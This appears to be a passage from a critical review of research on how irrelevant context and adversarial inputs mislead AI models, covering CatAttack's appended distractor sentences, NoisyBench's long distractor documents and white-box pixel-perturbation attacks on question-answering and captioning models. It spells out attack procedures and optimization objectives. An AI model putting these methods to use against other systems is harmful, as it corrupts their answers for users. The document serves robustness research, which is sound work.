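In GSM-IC, telling code-davinci-002 that some information might be irrelevant recovered only a quarter of its drop in performance. That instruction should cancel the implication that every fact matters, so a reasonable guess about what the questioner wanted probably doesn't explain the rest of the drop. However, OpenAI had built the model mainly to continue text and code, so it may not have followed the instruction well.

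*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes another way to avoid disputed items. Its test, GSM-DC, starts with a diagram of which quantities in a problem depend on which. Testers choose how many quantities that do not lead to the answer to add to the diagram, which is then turned into a written problem. The diagram shows which quantities are irrelevant, so nobody has to judge this from the sentences, and testers can check a model's solution step by step against the correct path.

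#### The missing comparison with people

Neither GSM-IC nor GSM-NoOp includes scores from people on the same altered problems. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant facts made children and adults do worse on maths problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect a change of names to affect a schoolchild who understood the maths, but they did not test any schoolchildren. People might lose 2 points or 20 on the GSM-NoOp problems, and GPT-4o's 31.8-point loss would mean something quite different in each case.

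The nearest comparison with people comes from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which tested 142 people and 46 language models on questions about everyday causes and effects. People answered 71% correctly on average, and small changes to the wording often led both people and models into errors. The questions that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models. The paper describes both kinds of reasoning as graded pattern matching. But these were not maths problems with an added clause, and people may be much less easily misled when they only have to count objects.

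The other main claim in *GSM-Symbolic*, that models do worse when only the names and numbers change, is also disputed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this comparison on 20 of the original open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for 4 of the 8 cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences would not be significant under their critics' statistical assumptions, but they reject those assumptions because someone who truly understood a problem would solve every version of it. Długosz and colleagues did not study the irrelevant clauses. The drops on GSM-NoOp are also much larger, so this criticism does little to explain them.

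### Unrelated remarks and reasoning models

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for remarks that mislead a reasoning model when appended to any maths problem at all. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the researchers searched on a cheaper surrogate. Their procedure, CatAttack, had four steps in its first version, from March 2025:

1. GPT-4o added text to 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved, revising each up to 20 times. It found an alteration that made V3 fail on 574 of them, or 35%.
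2. The researchers tried these 574 on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. R1 gave an apparently wrong answer to 114, a transfer rate of about 20%.
3. They read the altered problems and solved them by hand. Only 60% had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those. Roughly half of the 114 apparent successes were therefore genuine.
4. From these they picked three additions that did not depend on the problem: a piece of advice about saving, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting an answer.

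The advice about saving led to the same kind of error as the small kiwis. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns back the cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue must be $2,500 + $1,500 = $4,000. The researchers added the sentence "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." The model's answer changed to $4,625, which is the result if only 80% of her monthly profit goes towards the cost of the store ($2,500 / 0.8 + $1,500). The model probably included the advice in its calculation, and someone defending it could again argue that the added sentence was relevant.

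When "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives" was added to a problem about coin flips, the model's answer changed from the correct 7/128 to 7/32. Neither earlier explanation fits this case, because the sentence contains no number and suggests no operation. The extra text may have disturbed the calculation in some other way, or the model may have made a mistake that it would sometimes make anyway.

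A suggested answer, such as "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", gives the model a false hint, so it is not really irrelevant. The right answer stays the same, but an error may come from relying too much on the user's suggestion. The published example is also confusing because it lists a change from 171.43 to 160, although 160 is the right answer.

#### Large multiples of small error rates

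Rajeev and colleagues tested the three remarks on 225 problems from nine sources, with R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's answers. Without the remarks, R1 got 1.5% of the problems wrong. At least one of the three remarks led it to a wrong answer on 4.5%. The abstract reports this as an increase of more than 300%, but it is an increase of 200%, or 3 percentage points (about seven of the 225 problems).

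The table shows this alongside the other tests. The error rates for GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp, and the smaller model's rate without a distractor, are calculated from the published figures.

| Test and model | Errors without distractor | Errors with distractor | Increase in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC, code-davinci-002 | 5.0% | 27.6% | 22.6 | 5.5 |
| GSM-NoOp, Phi-3-mini | 19.3% | 82.0% | 62.7 | 4.2 |
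| GSM-NoOp, GPT-4o | 5.1% | 36.9% | 31.8 | 7.2 |
| GSM-NoOp, o1-preview | 7.3% | 22.6% | 15.3 | 3.1 |
| CatAttack, DeepSeek R1 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| CatAttack, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.8% | 8.0% | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Adding an irrelevant sentence roughly tripled errors for both o1-preview and R1, but o1-preview got about 15 more problems in every hundred wrong and R1 got 3 more. Estimating how often a model will fail requires the absolute increase, while the multiple is more useful for judging whether the sentence had any effect.

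Even the threefold increase overstates the effect of a single remark. The combined figure counts a problem as failed if R1 errs on any of three attempts, while the normal rate appears to be for one attempt. If R1 erred at random on 1.5% of attempts, three attempts without any remark would produce at least one error on 4.4% of the problems. Errors probably cluster on the hardest problems, so the true figure would be lower, but some of the increase comes from counting three attempts instead of one.

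When each sentence was added on its own, the suggested answer doubled R1's errors, the advice about saving multiplied them by 1.7, and the cat sentence did not raise them. The cat sentence raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter, so neither model's result supports the abstract's claim that this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The remarks also led to longer answers. R1's answer was more than twice its original length on 16.2% of the altered problems, and the smaller model's was on 32.5%. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, the figures were 9.9% and 6.0%. Longer answers cost more and take more time, even when they are right. But the length of a reasoning model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, so some of these answers would have been long without the remark.

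Press reports mostly repeated the relative increases in errors. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* reported that three sentences cause "300 percent more errors". Safety News, in *Outfox AI with a cat*, mentions further tests on the models Qwen 3 and Phi-4, in which the odds of a wrong answer rose by as much as 700%. That is an eightfold increase, which could take a model from 0.5% errors to 4%, or from 10% to 80%. No one appears to have published a repeat of CatAttack on the leading models of late 2025 or 2026.

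## Irrelevant documents given to reasoning models

CatAttack added one remark to a maths problem. In everyday use, the irrelevant material can be much longer, because many systems put search results, tool outputs and earlier conversation before the user's question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on such material.

Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from eleven existing datasets. Three of the datasets require facts from documents, and three contain competition maths, science questions and logic puzzles. Three more test for social bias or ask the model about itself. In the last two, both from a test called TauBench, the model handles requests from shop and airline customers using software tools. Each model answered the questions under four conditions:

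1. Clean: the question comes without distractors.
2. Random documents: unrelated documents from another test come before the question.
3. Random chat history: other people's conversations with a chatbot come before it.
4. Hard negatives: the added text resembles the question but should be of no use in answering it. The three document datasets already included such texts, and Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the rest.

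Most of these distractors were over 12,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), whereas AddSent added a single sentence.

Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, to 62.5 with random chats and to 48.0 (a 38.3% drop) with hard negatives. Scores fell far more on some tasks than on others. With hard negatives, the model's score fell from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition maths, but from 74.8 to 25.2 on the shop tasks and from 87.3 to 37.4 on the multi-step questions of MuSiQue.

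Gemini-2.5-Pro's 50-point loss on the NoisyBench version of MuSiQue is surprisingly large. DeepSeek-R1 lost 12.8 points on the same version. In CRiT-QA, which also starts from MuSiQue questions, false lines of reasoning lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by only about 5 to 8 points. The two tests use different paragraphs and scoring, so their results don't contradict each other outright, but the loss on one dataset is weak evidence of how easily irrelevant text misleads Gemini-2.5-Pro in general.

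### The fall of "up to 80%"

The abstract of *Lost in the Noise* reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. This figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the answers of the much larger R1. It also depends on how Lee and colleagues average the eleven scores. They use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

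$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}}$$

A very small score has a very large reciprocal, so it can dominate the result. With hard negatives, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 on the shop tasks, down from 10.2. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, and all eleven reciprocals add up to only 1.743. One dataset therefore accounts for 72% of the sum:

$$H_{\text{clean}} = \frac{11}{0.339} = 32.4 \qquad H_{\text{hard}} = \frac{11}{1.743} = 6.3$$

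This is the reported fall of about 80%. The ordinary mean, which adds the scores and divides by eleven, gives a different picture:

$$M_{\text{clean}} = \frac{533.2}{11} = 48.5 \qquad M_{\text{hard}} = \frac{294.7}{11} = 26.8$$

This measure falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%. Without the shop tasks, the harmonic mean falls by 51%.

The scoring rule for TauBench makes very low scores more likely because a model gets credit for a task only if all of its several attempts succeed. On the other datasets, one successful attempt is enough. A model that completes a task half the time would score well under that rule but badly under TauBench's.

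The table compares the two averages for all seven models. The ordinary means and the falls based on them are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Clean, ordinary mean | Hard negatives, ordinary mean | Fall by ordinary mean | Fall by harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 20.6% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 24.7% | 34.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26.1% | 35.4% |
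| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 28.9% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 40.3 | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36.3% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 80.6% |

The harmonic mean is a reasonable choice for finding models that do well on every task, but it exaggerates how many more questions a model gets wrong. The losses are substantial by either measure. Gemini-2.5-Pro still loses more than gpt-oss-120b, which supports Lee and colleagues' point that the best model on clean questions isn't always the most robust.

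Lee and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models lost less performance when given irrelevant documents. Most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and almost none between 14 and 32 billion. Lee and colleagues tested no models from 2026, and much stronger models have since appeared.

### Whether the hard negatives are valid

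Lee and colleagues told Gemini-2.5-Pro to write long, distracting documents that leave the right answer unchanged. A language model then checked whether each document fitted the question without altering it, and whether it contained or implied the right answer. These checks removed 2.7% of the items. Lee and colleagues report no human checks or human scores.

The instructions for the checks suit a wrong choice in a multiple-choice question, but not a document of several thousand words. They describe the distractor as an "incorrect option", and one check, for example, is whether it is a date when the right answer is a date. Another is whether the distractor could itself count as an answer, but this can miss a story that makes another answer defensible without stating it.

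One published item from BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to have this fault. The right answer in BBQ is often that the passage doesn't give enough information. In this item, two parents, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar, refuse to sign a permission slip, and the question is who strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is "Not enough info", but the model answered "Noor Al-Mutairi". Judging by the model's written reasoning, the distractor contained stories about the same two people, and in one, Noor listened to her husband and accepted his view. A person who took the stories as part of the passage might well give the same answer.

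The prompt may have encouraged this. The model's reasoning on the same question without distractors mentions an instruction that each document "advocates for one specific option". If the prompt included that instruction, the model was told to treat the documents as evidence.

Some of the most striking results came from BBQ, where hard negatives lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 93.0 to 33.7 and Gemini-2.5-Pro's from 94.0 to 60.5. With random documents, the two models scored 87.0 and 90.0. Lee and colleagues nonetheless cite the hard-negative drops as proof that random, harmless text can make a model misbehave.

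In the airline tasks, the published distractor describes frequent-flyer benefits and credit card offers, and it is written to the customer, not the agent under test. A language model plays the customer in TauBench, so the added text may have confused the customer as well as the agent.

Random documents and chats are less likely to create a second defensible answer, but they still lowered scores. On an ordinary average, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost about 8% with random documents and 16% with random chats. These are safer estimates of the effect of irrelevant text, although they also include any effect of the much longer prompt.

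### Longer reasoning and more distraction

Longer reasoning might let a model notice that a text is irrelevant, but it also gives the model more opportunity to work that text into its answer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested this with very simple questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. A question begins "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The distractors are either statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code. The answer is always 2.

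They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked the model to do more or less reasoning, usually with a stated token limit. In the natural set-up, they collected five answers to each question without mentioning length, and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4 got almost every item with probability statements right when it reasoned little or not at all. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% in both set-ups. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on items with five distractors in the natural set-up, but showed no such fall in the controlled one. OpenAI's o3 remained fairly steady, and it did better when asked to reason more if the distractors were code.

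The natural set-up can't show that long reasoning causes errors. A model that is already confused may write more, so the longest answers would be the worst even if length did no harm. The controlled set-up is better evidence because the researchers changed the length themselves. On these counting questions, it provides evidence that longer reasoning harms Claude Opus 4's performance, but no such evidence for R1.

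Gema and colleagues found no decline with longer reasoning on GSM-IC, the maths problems with an added sentence about another person. The effect seems to depend on distractors that invite a complicated calculation. In their written reasoning, models often considered the distractors, then the simple answer, then the distractors again.

A variant of the test imitated famous puzzles. One item mentions a room of people in which there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the familiar wording often led models to recognize the birthday paradox and attempt a long calculation. In the controlled set-up, both Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse on this variant when the researchers asked for longer reasoning, so longer reasoning seems to harm R1 here as well. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because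 they made the puzzle harder to recognize. A person might also suspect that the question contained a mistake, but Gema and colleagues did not test people.

Lee and colleagues repeated the natural set-up on NoisyBench. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on all of them. Models also wrote longer reasoning when the distractor resembled the question more closely, perhaps because they were checking or using it. Since Lee and colleagues did not control the length, the direction of causation is unclear.

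Lee and colleagues also tested the models as agents, with tools such as document search and a calculator. The tools raised scores on clean questions, but in all three distractor conditions the agents scored lower than the same models without tools. Lee and colleagues suggest that agents rely on whatever their tools return, carry early mistakes into later steps, and run further searches based on misleading text. These explanations are plausible, but the final scores don't show which of them are correct. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately hid a competing task in the prompt, which sharply lowered accuracy.

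Lee and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking as it answered the simple counting questions from Gema and colleagues. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The model put far more attention on the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This agrees with the written reasoning, but it doesn't prove that attention caused the errors because, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, a model may attend to a sentence in order to reject it.

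### Rewarding the search for useful text

Lee and colleagues tried to make three of the models more robust. Changing the prompt did little, and training on worked answers usually made the models worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones, did better. The researchers compared rewarding only the right final answer with also rewarding the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful information. Another language model decides when to give this additional reward, which they call the Rationale-Aware Reward, or RARE.

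With hard negatives, the ordinary reward raised the 8-billion-parameter model's harmonic mean from 6.3 to 23.4, and adding RARE raised it to 25.6, so most of the gain came from the ordinary reward. The published increase of 306% is again in the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean rose by 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. Qwen3-30B started at 41.6 and gained less than a point from the ordinary reward and about two more from RARE.

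One of the largest published gains is probably wrong. Lee and colleagues report an average of 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents after training with RARE, but the harmonic mean of its eleven scores is about 44.6. Using 44.6, the improvement over the untrained model is 25% instead of 55%.

As with AddSent, a model might learn to recognize the style of its training distractors. Lee and colleagues generated the hard negatives for training and most of those for testing with the same procedure, although they checked that the texts did not overlap. The document datasets offer a better test because their hard negatives come from a different source. On MuSiQue, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 8.1 to 30.3, so it had learned more than the style of one generator. Qwen3-4B improved only from 17.5 to 20.5.

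### Steadiness under distraction as a measure of confidence

As Lee and colleagues added more hard negatives, the models became less certain of their answers. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) uses a related effect to estimate how much to trust a model's answer, by checking whether the model keeps that answer when a distractor suggests a different one.

The aim is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. CaliDist works on questions with a fixed set of possible answers and normally uses one distractor for each answer the model did not choose. Let $p_0$ be the model's confidence in its original answer, and $p_j$ its confidence in the answer it gives with distractor $j$ out of $k$. The method calculates three quantities:

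$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,:\,\text{answer changed}} p_j \qquad \delta = \left|\,p_0 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\right| \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ measures how often and how confidently the model switches, $\delta$ measures how much its average confidence shifts, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method rescales $\lambda$, converts it into a factor between 0 and 1, and multiplies the original confidence by this factor without changing the answer. It fits the conversion on 200 separate questions.

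Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence 0.9. With one distractor it switches to a different answer with confidence 0.8, and with another it keeps its original answer with confidence 0.6. Then $\mu$ = 0.4, $\delta$ = 0.2 and $\lambda$ = 3. If it had kept its answer both times with an average confidence of 0.89, $\lambda$ would be 100.

Oddly, $\lambda$ would again be about 100 if the model switched its answer both times but its average confidence fell only from 0.9 to 0.899. Jawad and Caragea say that frequent switching lowers the score regardless of $\delta$, but this holds only when $\mu$ is almost exactly 1.

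The method still worked well in experiments on six models and seven datasets, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23% to 7%. In overconfident models, lowering every confidence score could produce part of this improvement, so it also matters whether the new scores separate right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3 8B, the new scores did this better than the old ones on all four datasets tested. On a test of everyday knowledge, the chance that a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one rose from 70% to 78%.

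CaliDist can also use the confidence that a model states when asked, instead of the probabilities it assigns to its answers. With stated confidence, the average gap fell from 18% to about 10% for Llama-3.1 8B and from 15% to between 6% and 8% for Qwen3 8B. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method brought large gains with the probabilities but made little difference with stated confidence. The four open models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Jawad and Caragea do not settle whether large models change their answers often enough for the method to work.

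Many of their distractors are also relevant to the question. Some are claims that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and others are questions about whether a different answer could be right, much like the false hint in CatAttack. CaliDist therefore mainly measures how easily a suggestion sways the model. This matters less than it would in a test of accuracy, because the method doesn't count a changed answer as an error. It works as long as changes are more common when the original answer was wrong, and Jawad and Caragea found this pattern in all four models for which they plotted it.

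## Pixel changes against early image question-answering models

By 2017, researchers could reliably mislead image classifiers with pixel changes that, unlike a distractor in a paragraph, may be hard for a person to notice. A classifier only gives a picture one label from a fixed list, whereas models for visual question answering also take a question as input. Many of them first locate the part of the picture the question concerns, which might have made them harder to mislead. In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested two such models and a captioning model.

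### How the search for a perturbation works

In this white-box attack, the tester has the model's parameters and chooses a picture, a question and a wrong answer, called the target. The model assigns a probability to each answer on a fixed list, typically the 3,000 most frequent answers in its training data, and gives the most probable one. The tester uses the parameters to calculate whether raising each pixel value slightly would make the target more or less probable. They then change all the pixel values slightly to make the target more probable, and repeat the process.

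Xu and colleagues look for the altered picture that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\xi = L(y^t) + \lambda_1\,\mathbf{1}[y^p \neq y^t]\,\big(\log K - L(y^p)\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(0,\; d(x^*, x) - B + \kappa\big)$$

- $x$ is the original picture and $x^*$ the altered one.
- $y^t$ is the target, and $y^p$ is the answer the model currently gives.
- $L(y)$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$, given $x^*$ and the question. A probability of 0.001 gives 6.9, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.1.
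- $K$ is the number of possible answers.
- $\mathbf{1}[y^p \neq y^t]$ is 1 while the model's answer differs from the target, and 0 once they match.
- $d(x^*, x)$ is the distance between the two pictures, $B$ is the limit on it, and $\kappa$ is a small safety margin.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the second and third terms. Xu and colleagues used 1 and 10.

The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. The second falls as the model's current answer becomes less probable, and $\log K$ keeps this term from going below zero. The third is a penalty that applies only when the distance comes close to the limit, so it doesn't push the search to shrink a change that is already small enough. The search starts from the picture with random noise added and runs for at most 1,000 rounds.

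The distance is the root mean square of the changes to the $N$ pixel values:

$$d(x^*, x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x^*_i - x_i)^2}$$

The limit was 20 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 8% of the range, and the average distance was below 10. The limit applies to an average, so single pixels can change by more than 20. Xu and colleagues judged the altered pictures hard to tell from the originals, but they did not test this with viewers. A change near the limit would probably show as grain on a smooth surface such as a clear sky, so "hard to notice" is a safer description than "invisible". Visible grain does not by itself make an item invalid.

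### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain with a very simple model why such small changes can have a large effect. The model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the perturbation, the new score is

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

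If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation that raises the score most adds $\varepsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every pixel with a negative weight. Each change raises the score slightly, and the total increase is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, moving each by 0.01 is a change of two or three levels out of 255. With weights of average size 0.01, the score shifts by

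$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 15$$

If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two labels, as in many simple classifiers, this multiplies the odds by more than three million. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.04 if all the weights have size 0.01. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still be vulnerable to a chosen perturbation.

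Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks, though more complicated, behave almost linearly because their designers build them to be easy to train. As evidence, they calculated the best direction for each pixel only once and took a single step. A step of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, changed the label the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph of a panda.

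*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the assumption of linearity. The networks it tested consist of many linear pieces, and the linear explanation predicts that a picture and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. However, a network's output can still change almost linearly along a path that crosses many pieces, so the finding is strong evidence against exact linearity but weaker evidence against the idea that many small effects add up.

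### Success rates and attention maps

The two question-answering models had very different designs. MCB, which won a 2016 competition in visual question answering, uses the same network for every question. N2NMN, from 2017, assembles a network from smaller modules for each question.

| Type of target | Attempts | MCB | N2NMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong answer, chosen by hand | 100 | 100% | 100% |
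| Answer from the dataset | 30,000 | 94.7–95.2% | 94.3–96.2% |
| Answer of the wrong type for the question | 500 | 7.8% | 4.6% |

For the first test, Xu and colleagues picked 100 questions that both models had answered correctly. They gave each question a target answer that suited the question but was wrong for the picture. These are the clearest adversarial examples in the study, because each question has a definite right answer that both models gave before the image was changed.

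The second test combined 6,000 pairs of questions and answers with five pictures, and the ranges in the table give the lowest and highest rates for a single picture. Because the pairs came from other pictures, many questions were unrelated to the picture being tested and had no right answer. Some targets may also have needed no attack, since the common pairs included "Is it raining?" with the answer "no". But the scoring was strict, and counted "left" as a failure if the target was "to left". The test is therefore better evidence of how far a tester can control the answer than of how often a perturbation turns a right answer into a wrong one.

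The choice of picture hardly mattered. When Xu and colleagues tried ten question-answer pairs on 5,000 pictures, the search succeeded on every picture for nine pairs and on none for the tenth. The pair that failed was different for each model; for N2NMN, it was "Who manufactured this plane?" with the target "japan".

Both models also compute an attention map, which gives more weight to the parts of the picture that matter for the question. The perturbations shifted the maps' focus to the wrong parts. In one picture, both maps focused on a stop sign, but after the change they focused on a street sign, which the models misidentified as a one-way sign. In another, the focus moved from rail tracks to windows that looked like those of a bus. A few selected pictures can't show how often this happens. But the model calculates the map and the answer from the same image vectors, so a perturbation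 can make both wrong, and the map is not an independent check on the answer.

Of the 100 adversarial examples computed on MCB for the first test, 79 also worked on N2NMN, and 60 of those computed on N2NMN also worked on MCB. Xu and colleagues attribute this high rate of transfer to the two models' shared image encoder, ResNet-152.

### Answers that do not fit the question

The attack nearly always failed when the target answer was the wrong type for the question. In this third test, Xu and colleagues took 100 questions that began with "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" or "Where", and gave each a target from another type, such as a colour for a "How many" question. With five pictures per question, the attack reached the target in only 7.8% of attempts on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. An older attack did slightly worse.

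Xu and colleagues attribute this to the language prior, a model's tendency to give the answer that usually goes with a question, whatever the image shows. In the training data, the answers to "How many" questions are usually numbers and almost never colours. The question largely determines which answers are possible, and the image vectors determine which of them the model gives. Because the perturbation changes the image vectors but not the question, a tester who controls the pixels can change which of the possible answers the model gives but has much less influence over which answers are possible.

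A further experiment supports this account. Xu and colleagues asked each model "What sport is this?" about 5,000 pictures and counted how often it gave each answer. They then changed the pixels of a single picture to try to make the model give each of these answers. They succeeded with all of them, and the more frequent answers tended to reach higher probabilities.

The two results also show that the models used the picture. If the question alone had determined the answer, changing the pixels could not have produced a plausible wrong one. But the picture's influence was mostly limited to selecting among answers that training had made likely.

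An attack could make a model answer wrongly and still count as a failure, because success required the target answer. In one failed attempt on MCB, the question was "What animal is next to the man?" and the target answer was "partly". After the perturbation, the model's most probable answers were "yes" at 4.2%, "middle" at 4.1% and "on wall" at 4.0%. None of these is an animal, so the perturbation had made the answer wrong without producing the target. The example also shows that the language prior does not strictly exclude answers of the wrong type. The 7.8% success rate measures how well the tester could control the answer, and a test that counted any wrong answer as a success would probably have given a higher figure.

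N2NMN gave fewer distinct answers to the question about sports than MCB did, and its answers fitted the question better. Xu and colleagues suggest that this stronger language prior partly explains why N2NMN was slightly harder to attack. The advantage is doubtful, because a model that names a common sport whatever the picture shows will resist changes to the pixels but also overlook what is in the picture.

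### False captions

Captioning models write a sentence instead of choosing from a list of answers, so a tester has to control the whole sentence. Xu and colleagues tested DenseCap, which first draws boxes around regions of a picture and then describes each region. To keep the boxes and change only the descriptions, they treated the target caption as correct for every real region when searching for pixel changes.

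The attack on DenseCap failed for only 17 of 5,000 combinations of pictures and target captions, but it counted as a success if just one of the five highest-ranked captions resembled the target. Success rates were much lower under a stricter measure that required identical wording. In one picture, DenseCap still drew boxes around the plates but described them as "a window on a building". This shows that a model can locate an object correctly and still describe it wrongly. It is not evidence that finding objects is naturally more robust than describing them, because the attack was designed to keep the boxes.

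Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, did require the exact caption. Their method, Show-and-Fool, attacked Show-and-Tell, a model from 2015 that writes one caption for a whole picture. It searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

$$c \sum_{t} \max\Big(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big) + \|\delta\|_2^2$$

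Here $S_t$ is the word the tester wants at position $t$, and $z_t^{(k)}$ is the model's score for word $k$ at that position. The sum pushes the score of each target word above those of all other words by a margin $\kappa$. The second term penalizes the size of the perturbation, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike the attack on MCB and N2NMN, this one always pushes toward a smaller perturbation.

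Show-and-Fool produced exactly the target caption for 95.8% of 1,000 pictures. For example, a picture of a stop sign received the caption "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed." At the usual input size for the model's encoder, the average change was equivalent to only about half a level on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

Chen and colleagues took the target captions from the model's own descriptions of other pictures. They explain that the model can't write a passive sentence, for instance, if it never saw one in training. These targets, like the plausible answers in the tests on MCB and N2NMN, were all within the model's usual range, so the 95.8% does not mean that a perturbation can make the model write any caption.

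A looser version of the attack required only that the caption contain certain words. With three required words, it succeeded on 96.0% of pictures. When the words were "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", the model captioned a picture of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

Chen and colleagues also tried attacking the encoder alone. They changed pictures until the encoder, used as a classifier, gave a chosen wrong label, which worked every time. But the caption contained that label, or a broader term for it, in only 22.4% of cases with one method and 34.5% with another, although the changes were larger. Making the encoder misclassify a picture is therefore often not enough to control the caption.

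### Predictive patterns that people do not see

The linear argument accounts for how small effects add up, but not for why a model gives weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggest that the patterns help predict the correct label. Training rewards correct predictions, so a classifier uses any pattern that improves them, including patterns that mean nothing to people.

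They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. For two classes, with the label $y$ equal to 1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an adversary has made the most damaging change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

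A feature that meets only the first condition is useful but non-robust. The shape of an ear would probably meet both conditions. A faint texture that appears with cats in the dataset might meet only the first, because a small perturbation could erase it or replace it with the texture that appears with dogs.

The main experiment tests whether perturbations really contain such features. It uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

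1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They perturbed every training picture until this classifier assigned it to the next class on the list. A cat, for example, became a "deer". The limit was equivalent to an average change of about 2.3 levels on the scale from 0 to 255.
3. They labelled each picture with its new class. To a person, the whole training set now looked mislabelled, with clear pictures of cats under the label "deer".
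4. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

The new classifier got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. If it had learned only from what people can see, it would have labeled ordinary cats "deer" and scored close to zero. So it must have learned something about real deer from the perturbations that turned cats into "deer".

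When the researchers chose the new class at random, the score was 63.3%. This is weaker evidence, because a perturbation could also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. In the first version, the visible features clearly point to the wrong label, so they can't explain the success. On larger photographs in nine classes, the first version scored 64.4% and the random version scored 87.9%.

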